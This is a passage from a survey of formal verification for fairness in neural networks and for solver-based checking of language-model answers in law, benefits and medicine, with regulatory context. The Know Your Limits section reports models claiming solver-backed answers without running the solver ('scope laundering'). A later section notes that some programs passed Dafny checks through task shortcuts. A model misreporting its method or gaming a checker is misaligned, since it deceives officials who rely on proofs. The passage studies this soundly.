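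f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every x in X and all values s₁ and s₂

where f is the decision, for example whether to investigate a claim. An official can check the property for one claimant by running the network once for each nationality.

### Joining two copies of the network

*CertiFair* (2022) compares two runs of a network by building a "product network" that contains two copies of the original and returns both outputs. An ordinary verifier can then search the product network for a counterexample.

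Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, use a small hiring network as an example. It reads an interview score i from 1 to 5, years of experience e from 0 to 5, and gender g (0 for a woman, 1 for a man). It recommends hiring if

o = 0.2 · ReLU(2i + 0.5g + 1.2e) − ReLU(−0.2i + 0.7g + 0.4e)

is above zero. A violating pair must meet these conditions:

1 ≤ i ≤ 5 and 0 ≤ e ≤ 5, the same i and e in both copies
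g = 0 in the first copy and g = 1 in the second
o > 0 in one copy and o ≤ 0 in the other

One solution is i = 1 and e = 3, where the woman gets 0.12 and the man −0.48.

A single counterexample refutes the property, but the employer can't tell from it how common such cases are. FairQuant, a tool by Kim and colleagues, therefore also computes the share of inputs for which it can prove equal treatment. It bounds the output separately for women and men, and splits the inputs into smaller blocks if the bounds are inconclusive. For interview scores of 4 or 5, the output is at least 1.49 for women and at least 1.0 for men, so everyone is hired. This proves equal treatment for 12 of the 30 pairs, and a score of 3 adds another six. Checking the remaining 12 by hand shows that six are fair and six are not, so the network treats both people equally in 24 of the 30 pairs.

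This method can prove a block fair only if everyone in it gets the same decision. With continuous inputs such as income, some blocks always contain people just above the decision threshold and people just below it. The method can't prove those blocks fair, even if the network ignores gender.

### Results on census, credit and court data

In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) collected 25 networks with at most a few hundred ReLUs. The networks were trained on three public datasets: Adult (US census records, used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000), German Credit (the credit risk of 1,000 borrowers) and Bank Marketing (whether a client will open a term deposit). Given the whole problem, the SMT solver Z3 settled only one network within 30 hours. Their tool, Fairify, first divides the inputs into up to 16,000 blocks and removes the ReLUs that are inactive throughout a block.

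Fairify refuted individual fairness for 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes per network and left six open. With an hour, it refuted three of those six, but it proved none of the networks fair. Biswas and Rajan call the settled networks "verified", which a reader could easily mistake for a proof of fairness.

These counterexamples are easy to read, unlike those for the message filter. One pair consists of two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in the protected attribute. A lawyer can see what is wrong with the decision but may question whether such people exist.

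Kim and colleagues tested the same 25 networks and seven of their own, trained on COMPAS records of criminal defendants to predict reoffending. FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32. The table shows how much of the input space it could prove fair or refute. A block counts as refuted only if every pair in it violates the property, so the refuted share can be zero even when there are thousands of counterexamples.

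| Data and protected attribute | Networks | ReLUs | Proved fair | Refuted | Left open | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, age | 8 | 18–300 | 84–96% | 0% | 4–16% | 0.4–71 s |
| German Credit, age | 5 | 9–124 | 33–99.8% | 0% | 0.2–67% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult, gender | 12 | 10–200 | 19–91% | 0% | 9–81% | 1 s–8 min |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 97–98% | 2–3% | 0% | 0.01–101 s |

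The COMPAS networks are the largest and have the best results, but this is weak evidence of how well the method scales. Each counterexample accounts for exactly 0.16% of the inputs, which implies only about 625 possible pairs. Running the network 1,250 times would check every pair.

The percentages also refer to possible inputs, not to people. One German Credit network has more than 435 trillion possible inputs, while the dataset contains 1,000 applicants. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* that the share of people affected can differ widely from the share of inputs. For one COMPAS network with age as the protected attribute, 45% of the people in the dataset could get a different decision at a different age, compared with 11% of randomly generated inputs. For a Bank Marketing network, the share was lower among people (1%) than among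 random inputs (7%).

### Building or repairing a network to be fair

Since ordinary training produced no network that a verifier could prove fair, some researchers change the training. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start from a network with tiny random weights. Fairify proved such networks fair on six datasets, in 2 to 38 minutes each. However, their accuracy on COMPAS was 55.6%, little better than giving everyone the more common answer, which is always fair in this sense because everyone is treated the same.

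They then train the network while randomly changing the protected attribute in the examples, and argue that this keeps it fair, so nobody needs to verify the result. But their central theorem shows only that the network is "expected" to be fair after an update, and its proof uses averages and approximations that are accurate only for small changes. Unlucky random draws could still produce an unfair network, so a benefits office would have to run the verifier again after training.

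ProF, a method by Ma and colleagues, repairs a network that is already trained. It takes 100 people from the training data and uses interval bounds to adjust the network so that the features it computes for them depend less on the protected attribute. A mixed-integer program then finds a small change to the last layer that guarantees that the decision for each of the 100 stays the same whatever their protected attribute. The repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points.

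The proof covers only those 100 people and anyone who matches them in everything but the protected attribute. Across the full datasets, unfair decisions became much rarer but did not disappear. The share of people who received them fell from 10.56% to 0.43% on average across nine combinations of dataset and attribute. For race in the Adult data, it fell from 4.15% to 1.48%.

*SMiLE* (2025) enforces a guarantee over the whole input space, but it limits the difference between two scores instead of requiring the same decision. In its COMPAS experiments, the limit ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 on the logit scale, which the network converts into probabilities. A difference of 0.2 can turn a 50% risk of reoffending into 55%, and a difference of 1.0 can turn it into 73%. If a court treated everyone above 52% as high risk, even the strictest limit would allow race to change the decision.

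### A proof that leaves discrimination in place

Suppose the benefits office has a network with a perfect proof. The network reads the number of late forms l, the area p (0 for the north of the city, 1 for the south) and nationality n (0 for citizens, 1 for foreign nationals). It computes

r = ReLU(l + 2p + 0 · n − 1)

and recommends an investigation if r is at least 2. Nationality has a weight of zero, so two claimants who differ only in nationality always get the same score. The verifier proves individual fairness immediately.

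In the north, the office investigates people with three or more late forms. In the south, one late form is enough. Now suppose that 40% of claimants have at least one late form and 5% have at least three, with no difference between nationalities or areas. But most foreign nationals live in the south:

| | 200 foreign nationals | 800 citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the south | 160 | 80 |
| Investigated in the south | 64 | 32 |
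| Investigated in the north | 2 | 36 |
| Share investigated | 33% | 8.5% |

Foreign nationals are about four times as likely as citizens to face an investigation, although they submit their forms just as punctually. The postcode acts as a proxy, an input that carries information about the protected attribute. The proof remains correct because it compares a foreign national in the south only with a citizen in the south, while most citizens live in the north. Deleting nationality from the inputs would make the proof unnecessary but would not change any number in the table.

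### Group fairness and the population

Group fairness compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. The office could require

P(no investigation | foreign national) / P(no investigation | citizen) ≥ 0.8

In the example the ratio is 0.67/0.915, or about 0.73, so the property fails. But if one in ten foreign nationals lived in the south, the same share as among citizens, the same network would select 8.5% of each group for investigation and the ratio would be 1. A proof of group fairness therefore needs a model of the population as well as the network itself.

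In *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews proposed proving or disproving fairness relative to such a model. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) introduced FairSquare, a tool that computes the ratio for people who count as qualified. It uses an SMT solver to find boxes of inputs that all lead to the same event, such as a favourable decision for a qualified minority applicant, and adds up the boxes' probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of that event, and each new box raises it. Doing the same for the opposite event gives an upper bound, and the tool stops when the bounds are tight enough to decide whether the program is fair.

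A later tool, VeriFair, draws random people from the model instead, so it has a small chance of giving a wrong answer. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) acknowledges that FairSquare's guarantee is stronger in theory. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* uses case splits to verify demographic parity, which means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Probabilistic verification in general is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, whereas a verifier for individual fairness only has to find one violation.

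Group fairness has the opposite weakness to individual fairness. As Biswas and Rajan point out, it can miss discrimination that affects both groups equally. If a network scores equal numbers of women and men, and rejects 50 women because they are women and 50 men because they are men, the rejection rates match even though all 100 people were discriminated against.

### Constraints on proxies and causal definitions

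The office could address the postcode problem by treating the postcode as protected too. The verifier would then allow both nationality and postcode to differ between the two copies, and would find a violation at one late form. This works for a known proxy, but income, household size and first language may also carry information about nationality. If the office protects all of them, the network has little left to base a decision on. Verification can't determine which differences may count, so someone has to decide.

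A milder version lets the other attributes differ slightly. Biswas and Rajan suggest, for instance, that two people of different races whose ages differ by five years should get the same decision. If this holds over the whole input space, the network has to ignore age altogether, because a 20-year-old must get the same decision as a 25-year-old of another race, who must get the same decision as a 30-year-old of the first race, and so on. A limit on the difference in scores, like the one in *SMiLE*, avoids this problem because small differences can add up.

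Counterfactual fairness, a causal definition, requires that a person would have received the same decision if her protected attribute had been different. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that gender influences other features, so changing gender alone doesn't test this property. Checking it requires a causal model that specifies which other inputs would have changed.

In the benefits office, suppose landlords in the north reject foreign applicants. A foreign national who lives in the south and has one late form might then have lived in the north if she had been a citizen. The verifier should compare her with a citizen in the north, and it finds a violation. Suppose instead that nationality doesn't affect where people live, and that both depend on the city where their parents settled. Changing her nationality would leave her address the same, and the network would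 pass. Both causal models can produce exactly the same records. For a fixed causal model with simple rules, the check is still a search over two copies of the network, so the hard part is choosing the model.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) notes that nobody can generally validate the true causal model, and cites proposals to require approximate fairness under several plausible models. A verifier could check each one, but the result would still depend on which models were chosen. *FairPFN* (2025) notes that the original definition also assumes that no unobserved factor influences both the protected attribute and the outcome. The parents' city in the second story is such a factor if the office has no record of it.

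*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), citing work by Rosenblatt and Witter, treats counterfactual fairness as equivalent to demographic parity. In the second story, however, the network passes the causal test for counterfactual fairness but violates demographic parity by selecting foreign nationals for investigation far more often.

### Scores that courts and agencies use

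None of these experiments verified a score that a court or agency uses. The researchers trained the COMPAS networks themselves on published records of defendants, so the results do not show whether COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, treats people equally.

Many deployed scores are simple formulas that add points for factors such as earlier convictions. They need no neural network verifier, because anyone with the formula can see whether it adds points for a protected attribute. A scale that adds two points for defendants under 23 doesn't treat ages equally, and the open questions are whether the law allows this and which other factors act as proxies.

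Other scores, including COMPAS, are trade secrets. Fairify and FairQuant need the network's weights, so outsiders can't run them on a secret model. *FairProof* (2024) partly solves this by letting the owner issue a fairness certificate for one person's decision, using cryptography to keep the weights confidential. The certificate states how far the person's other attributes can change before a change in the protected attribute could alter the decision. It could help a claimant challenge a decision, but the owner has to agree to issue it, and it doesn't show whether her postcode served as a proxy for her nationality.

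## Checking a model's answer against formalised statutes and guidelines

A benefits office can use an SMT solver to check a letter written by a language model. The solver tests whether the letter's conclusion follows from the relevant rule and the facts of the case. Unlike the fairness tools, this check doesn't require access to the model's weights. However, the solver can't verify that the facts are right or that the rule was translated correctly into logic.

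### How a solver checks a benefit decision

Suppose the law grants income support to anyone who earns less than 1,200 a month and has lived in the country for at least 12 months, unless they are a full-time student. In logic, the rule is

entitled ⇔ income < 1,200 and months ≥ 12 and not student

where ⇔ means "exactly when". Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary text into logic by a language model. The model also reads the claimant's file and the letter, and turns them into statements that use the same terms, such as "income = 1,100".

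The solver then runs two tests. The first checks whether the rule, the facts and the opposite of the letter's conclusion can all be true at once. If they cannot, the conclusion follows and the letter is valid. The second checks whether the rule, the facts and the conclusion contradict one another.

| Facts in the file | Letter's conclusion | Could the opposite be true? | Could the conclusion be true? | Result |
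|---|---|---|---|---|
| income 1,100, 20 months, not a student | entitled | no | yes | valid |
| income 1,100, 20 months, not a student | not entitled | yes | no | contradicted |
| income 1,100, 20 months | entitled | yes | yes | undecided |

In the third case, the solver can return one scenario in which the claimant is a student and one in which she isn't, so the official knows what to ask her.

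Small differences in the translation can change these results. Statutes often grant a benefit "if" a person meets certain conditions, and readers understand that nobody else gets it. If the model translates "if" literally, the formula doesn't cover a claimant who earns 1,300, and the solver can't confirm that the office was right to refuse her.

### Writing statutes as programs

Statutes usually state a general rule and then add exceptions, sometimes many pages later. In 2021, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced Catala, a programming language with the same structure. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) explains its central construct, which consists of a condition, a result and a list of exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If none applies and the general condition holds, it returns the general result. If two or more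 exceptions apply, it reports a conflict. If no exception applies and the general condition fails, it reports a gap.

For example, another section of the law might grant income support to all single parents. For a single parent who studies full time, one exception then refuses support and the other grants it. Catala reports the conflict instead of choosing between them. A lawyer can then decide which section prevails, and the programmer can rank one exception below the other.

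Writing a statute in this form can expose errors in existing software. Heydari and Leowald report that Catala helped reveal a bug in the official program of the Caisse d'Allocations Familiales, which pays family benefits in France. The program departed from the legislature's intent on fine distinctions that only formalisation made visible.

A solver can also prove properties of such rules for all inputs, for example that nobody owes a negative amount of tax. This worst-case proof covers the rule engine but not the language model that fills in the form.

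Formalising a statute takes lawyers and programmers a lot of time, so researchers have tried to automate the work. In one experiment that Heydari and Leowald cite, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of the resulting code was syntactically valid. Syntactically valid code follows Catala's grammar but could still misstate the law, for example by using the wrong tax rate.

### Accurate answers that don't follow the logic

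In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) compared a solver with language models that answer on their own. They used ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a contract passage with a statement, and the task is to decide whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it or does neither.

The original labels reflect how people normally interpret contracts, so Wang and colleagues relabelled a subset according to strict logic. They changed 109 labels, 89 of them from a definite answer to "neither". For instance, one clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose the other party disclosed it for. It doesn't strictly follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state the purpose of the disclosure. Two annotators agreed on 81% of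 the labels, and a logician settled the rest. With added variants, the test set had 610 examples.

In the first method, the model answers directly. In the second, it translates the text into logic and works out the answer from the formulas itself. In the third, the solver Z3 evaluates the formulas. "Wrongly accepted" is the share of all examples in which a method reported that a statement followed when the right label was "neither".

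| Model | Accuracy: plain answer | Accuracy: model uses formulas | Accuracy: Z3 uses formulas | Wrongly accepted: plain | Wrongly accepted: model | Wrongly accepted: Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 20.3% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 12.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 17.4% | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 25.9% | 15.4% | 12.6% |
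| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 30.4% | 18.8% | 11.3% |

The second method was the most accurate for three of the five models. But the models often answered without running the solver, even though they were instructed to use it to get the answer. When Wang and colleagues ran the code themselves, they found many cases in which the model had given a definite answer but the solver's result was "neither". They call this scope laundering. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding the cases in which Qwen's code was invalid lowers its rate to 28.6%.

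Some of these unfaithful answers were probably correct. If a formula omits part of a clause, a model that has read the clause may still answer correctly when the solver, which has only the formula, does not. This would help explain why the second method was more accurate than the third for every model. But a model's claim to have used a solver is not evidence of a proof, so a benefits office would need a record of the solver's run.

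The solver method's accuracy is low partly because models sometimes fail to write usable code. After three repair attempts, DeepSeek still had no usable code for 23.6% of the examples. The solver's accuracy was about 59% on the rest, compared with 45% on all examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced usable code for every example, so newer models may largely avoid this problem.

For an office that sends out letters, wrongly accepted statements are the most important errors. Using Z3 resulted in the fewest of these errors for four of the five models, and with Claude it reduced them from 20.3% of all examples to 3.9%. The remaining errors arose in the translation into formulas, since Z3 evaluates the formulas as given.

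### Opposed agents in criminal cases

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Chinese criminal law called L4M, also known as L4L. Two language models extract facts and statutes from a case, one instructed to maximise the chance of conviction and the other the chance of acquittal. A third model turns both accounts into constraints for Z3. If the constraints conflict, Z3 returns a smallest set of conflicting statements, and the model responsible revises them. After at most three rounds of revision, another model writes the verdict.

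In one case, a man had sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets for 1,000 yuan. The prosecution model stressed his earlier convictions, and the defence model stressed the small quantity and his confession. Z3 checked the penalty levels from the most severe down, and only the lowest, at most three years in prison, fitted the facts. L4M's final prison sentence was two years, whereas the court had imposed one year and two months. Both sentences are within the legal range, so the range check can't show which is more appropriate.

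Chen and colleagues took 11,200 criminal cases from a public collection and scored the systems on a random sample whose size they do not state. As in the tests of clinical models, the F1 score penalises both missed and wrongly chosen provisions.

| Measure | L4M | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| F1, general provisions (such as repeat offending) | 0.35 | 0.24, Claude 4 Sonnet |
| F1, specific offences | 0.75 | 0.70, GPT-4o |
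| Average sentencing error, system chooses the statutes | 17.3 months | 16.0 months, Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Average sentencing error, correct statutes supplied | 12.1 months | 14.9 months, DeepSeek V3 |
| Consistent sentences within the legal range | 94.1% | 94.0%, o4-mini |

L4M was clearly better at choosing general provisions, but only 31% of its choices were correct. Its sentences were closest to the real ones only when the researchers supplied the correct statutes, which a court's software would have to find itself.

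Removing Z3 raised the sentencing error from 17.3 to 25.3 months, and Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that the solver is important. However, the three published scores for the version without Z3 are identical to those for another system in the comparison, GPT-4o with a tool that retrieves statutes. If the two are the same system, the version without Z3 also lacks the opposed agents, so the experiment doesn't isolate the solver's effect.

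### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells answer checks as part of Bedrock, its platform for language models. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (AWS, 2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (AWS, June 2026) repeats the figure and recommends the checks for healthcare and legal services, among other fields.

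*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, mostly from AWS; first version November 2025) describes a tool that formalises documents uploaded by customers, such as refund policies. The tool splits a document into passages, and a language model writes variables and logical rules for each one. The tool then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. It produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document. Customers can read the rules in structured English, correct them and test them with sample questions.

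To check an answer, three language models separately translate the question and the answer into facts and a conclusion. If the translations differ in meaning, the tool reports an ambiguity. Otherwise a solver determines whether the conclusion is valid, contradicted or undecided. The tool also reports when the facts conflict with the policy, when the text is too complex, and when the models cannot translate it.

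In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. The low-season fee is $37.50, down from $50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax brings the total to $35.75, which is more than she has. Visitors can instead pay part of the fee with credit, which costs 60 cents per dollar and lowers the senior discount to 25%. With $15 of credit, the visit costs about $35.34, which she can afford. The solver classified the chatbot's answer as undecided because its correctness depends on whether she uses credit, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted it.

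### What the 99% measures

An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness", but they use the word differently from people who verify networks. Their soundness is

1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

so a tool that rejected every answer would score 100%. Their test set has 563 questions with answers, 377 of them correct. It extends ConditionalQA, a dataset of questions whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. The tool judged each answer three times, which gives 1,689 decisions:

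| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS tool, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| AWS tool, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT, a checker without formal logic | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 10.8% |

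The tool that scored 99.4% approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and its ordinary accuracy was 42.4%. About one approval in 18 was wrong. An and colleagues argue that in regulated industries a wrong approval does more harm than a rejection, because a model can revise a rejected answer or an employee can take over. This is reasonable for a refund chatbot, but an official who receives an approved letter needs to know how often approved letters are wrong.

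That rate also depends on the share of draft letters that are wrong. If the tool approved correct and wrong letters at the same rates as in the test, about 11% of its approvals would be wrong in an office where half the drafts are wrong, and about 1% where a tenth are.

The researchers created most of the wrong answers in the test set mechanically, for example by removing a condition or reversing a "yes", and they acknowledge that real errors may differ. Because the tool judged every answer three times, the ten wrong approvals may involve as few as four answers. The extended dataset is not public, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly.

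The solver's advantage is clearer when a model keeps revising its answer until the checker approves it. A checker gives little protection if repeated revision can get an unsupported answer approved. The test set includes 14 questions that the source documents can't answer. After up to ten revisions, the solver-based AWS tool had approved an answer to one of them, the panel of three language-model judges had approved answers to nine, and three other checkers without a solver had approved answers to all 14.

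A hospital or office must still decide what to do with the result. According to its documentation, AWS returns the solver's findings to the customer's software but doesn't block the answer.

### Comparing several translations

Translating the same text several times and comparing the results can catch errors in the formulas. In the AWS test, requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169, so the share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%. The comparison can't detect a mistake that all three models make. Each model translates the question and answer separately, but all three use the same translation of the policy, so an error in that translation affects all of them.

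In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett check the translation of the rule itself. A model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and the English into logic again. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model looks for the step that went wrong and repairs it.

The test covered 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law and used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The formulas were equivalent for 45% to 66% of the rules before repair and 78% to 95% after it, depending on the model and the area of law. A separate, smaller language model then compared the original rules with the English reconstructions. It detected a serious change of meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed the solver's test and 28% of those that failed.

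The test is therefore informative but far from conclusive, because the second formula depends only on the English reconstruction and not on the statute. Suppose the first translation of the income-support rule drops the exception for students. An accurate reconstruction then describes a rule without the exception, an accurate second translation reproduces that rule, and the formulas match. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the solver can't detect such omissions. Exceptions were also among the features of the 26 rules that none of their repair methods could fix in at least one of the experiments.

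A correct verdict on a test case doesn't prove that the translation is correct. If a model writes 1,300 instead of 1,200 as the income limit, the solver still gives the right result for everyone who earns less than 1,200 or at least 1,300. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) studies this kind of error and trains a language model to judge whether a translation matches its source. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) samples many translations and filters them with an approximate equivalence test, but notes that an ambiguous sentence may have no single correct formula.

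Clinical rules raise the same problem. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) formalises the eligibility criteria of clinical trials. One model writes a specification, another writes a program, and Dafny's proof checker tests whether the two match. Even when the same model wrote both, they disagreed for about 40.7% of the documents. Swapping the roles of two different models changed the agreement rate by more than a factor of three. The strongest pair of models agreed less often than two copies of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

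A successful Dafny check could also be misleading, because some programs passed by exploiting a shortcut in the structure of the task. A hospital that used this method would need to check what each proof relied on. Treatment guidelines are likely to be even harder to formalise, since they often say to "consider" a drug without stating exactly when to give it.

### What lawyers add

An and colleagues tested the effect of human review on an airline's refund policy. They compared the automatic translation with one that a person had corrected over several hours, using 62 test cases:

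| | Correct answers approved (of 44) | Wrong answers approved (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Without review | 11 | 2 |
| With review | 20 | 0 |

Review helped in both respects, but the test was small. If the 18 wrong answers were a random sample, zero approvals would still be compatible with a true approval rate for wrong answers of up to 18.5% at 95% confidence. The reviewer had also used some of the test cases while correcting the policy, and only about a third were new.

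One correction involved an exception in another part of the document. The policy denies a refund to passengers who didn't take a flight that operated, but a later passage grants one to passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation turned both into unconditional rules. The tool then classified such a refusal as impossible, because the rules required both a refund and no refund. The reviewer could fix this by making the later passage an exception, a structure built into Catala.

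Other problems required a decision about what the policy means. The policy offers a refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight also qualify. A translator can write a precise formula for either reading, but only the airline or a court can choose between them.

AWS has since automated part of this work with a function that changes a policy until it passes the customer's tests (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). A policy that passes every test may still contain errors that the tests don't cover.

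### Verified law as a training signal

Heydari and Leowald also want to use the checker during training. A language model would translate statutes into an extended version of Catala, and a small program called the kernel would check the result. Training would reward the model fully if its translation was well formed and passed a set of tests, partly if it was well formed but failed some, and not at all otherwise. Similar methods have worked in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm a proof step by step.

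Catala and Z3 exist, but the extended language, the kernel and the training method are proposals. Heydari and Leowald give worked examples and say they have not benchmarked the system. They cite the AWS paper's 99% soundness as evidence that translation is feasible, although a checker can reach that score by approving very little.

They also argue that a model can't cheat a deterministic checker. This is true of the checks themselves, but a wrong translation can pass them. Their example is the German rule that moves a deadline falling on a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday to the next working day. Suppose a letter arrives on 31 January 2026 and the recipient has one month to respond. There is no 31 February, so the period ends on Saturday 28 February and the deadline moves to Monday 2 March.

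The kernel would prove for all inputs that the deadline never comes before the letter or before the unadjusted date. A program that did not account for Saturdays would also satisfy both conditions, but would wrongly give 28 February as the deadline. A test with a Saturday would catch the error, so the reward's reliability depends on the tests. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that their system can't guarantee a correct formalisation.

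### Wrong facts and disputed terms

Even with a perfect translation of the law, the answer can still be wrong if the extractor gets the facts wrong, as when it counted the claimant's bonus as monthly income. Comparing several models' readings of the file helps only if the models make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested a related weakness by adding legally relevant facts to case descriptions, such as the offender's surrender. L4M identified 56.25% of the provisions affected by these changes, about the same as DeepSeek V3 without a solver (55.93%).

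Even when everyone agrees on the facts, it can be unclear whether a legal term applies. Philosophers of law call this open texture. H. L. A. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, but people may disagree about toy cars, bicycles or a tank used as a war memorial. If income support required "reasonable efforts" to find work, a programmer could add a variable for reasonable efforts, but somebody would still have to decide whether three applications a month are enough, because the solver would accept either answer. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), a repost of an AWS article, states that the method "isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment".

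A checker can still verify the structure of such a decision. Heydari and Leowald use a test from US constitutional law in which courts weigh five factors to decide whether Congress may regulate an activity. Their kernel would check that an argument addresses all five in the right order and that its conclusion is consistent with the answers. It couldn't check the answers themselves, such as whether growing a plant at home is an economic activity.

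Wang and colleagues propose consulting lawyers only when the solver can't decide a question. The solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle it, and a lawyer would accept or reject them. In the income-support example, the official might only have to decide whether three applications count as reasonable efforts. This would save time, but the answer would still depend on the rest of the rule being translated correctly.

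Heydari and Leowald expect open texture to shrink as courts decide more cases. If a court has ruled that mopeds are vehicles because they are fast and dangerous to pedestrians, a checker could use that precedent for a motorised scooter, since the same reason applies. But courts can reject an earlier classification. Heydari and Leowald mention a case in which a US appeals court followed a precedent about a construction platform and held that a dredge, a machine for digging under water, was not a vessel. A checker with that precedent among its rules would have approved the decision, but the Supreme Court reversed it.

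## What regulators require and what is in use

The main rules for medical devices in the United States and the European Union do not require a formal proof about a neural network, and neither does the EU's AI Act for software that courts and benefits offices use. Regulators mostly ask for tests. A developer may add a proof, but no rule specifies how much weight regulators should give it.

### What the FDA asks device makers for

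The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software that counts as a device. Its most detailed advice on neural networks is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft. On 1 October 2026 the agency made finalising it a top priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will not be binding. In FDA guidance, "should" indicates a recommendation, and manufacturers can satisfy the law in another way.

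Under the draft, the manufacturer should test the model on data independent of the training data and keep the test data hidden from the developers. It should set the criteria for success and justify the number of patients in advance. It should report results separately by sex, age, race, hospital, equipment and other factors. Where the risk justifies it, the manufacturer should also test how foreseeable changes in the inputs affect the model's performance.

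The draft's sections on model description, validation and monitoring do not mention formal proofs. They mention "software verification", which in device regulation means any objective evidence that software meets its requirements, not necessarily a formal proof. The FDA wants this evidence filed under software testing.

If a study of the vancomycin network covers 300 patients and finds no overdose, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the overdose rate at 95% confidence. For a subgroup of 30 patients, the limit is 11.6%. The draft doesn't call for subgroups large enough to be statistically conclusive unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about them. A proof that the network never exceeds the dose limit would also cover combinations of age, weight and temperature that no study patient had, but only the study could show whether the patients recovered.

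A manufacturer could submit both. The FDA encourages companies that use novel validation methods to talk to it early, and a dose limit is the sort of performance specification a device has to meet consistently. When the FDA authorises a new type of low- or moderate-risk device, it can set "special controls" that later devices of that type must also satisfy, and it could in principle make a proved dose limit one of them.

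### Retraining after approval

A retrained network needs a new proof and may also need a new FDA review. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they plan to make and how they will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan, they can make those changes without another application. The FDA has issued final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

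A plan for the vancomycin network could require a verifier to prove the dose limit again before each new version is used. An accuracy test would be a poor substitute, because the networks that Le and Cao trained differed widely in how many robustness proofs succeeded, even when they were almost equally accurate.

Training many versions of a network and keeping the one with the most proofs may not help either. Le and Cao split their 100 test images in half and compared each network's results on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits but fell as low as 0.31 for pictures of frost on Mars, so a network that did well on one half often did no better than the others on the second. This problem affects proofs about individual images. It doesn't affect the dose limit, because a proof of that limit covers every input in the range.

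Patients may also change while the network stays the same. The FDA recommends that manufacturers watch for shifts in the input data and in the patient population, although it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices that resemble one already on the market. Part of this monitoring is simple for a verified network, because software can check whether each patient's data fall within the ranges covered by the proof and alert the clinician if they don't.

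### Software the FDA doesn't review

The FDA may never review some of the software used on a hospital ward. According to the Congressional Research Service, US law excludes administrative software, electronic patient records and some decision support from the definition of a medical device. Decision support is exempt only if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations.

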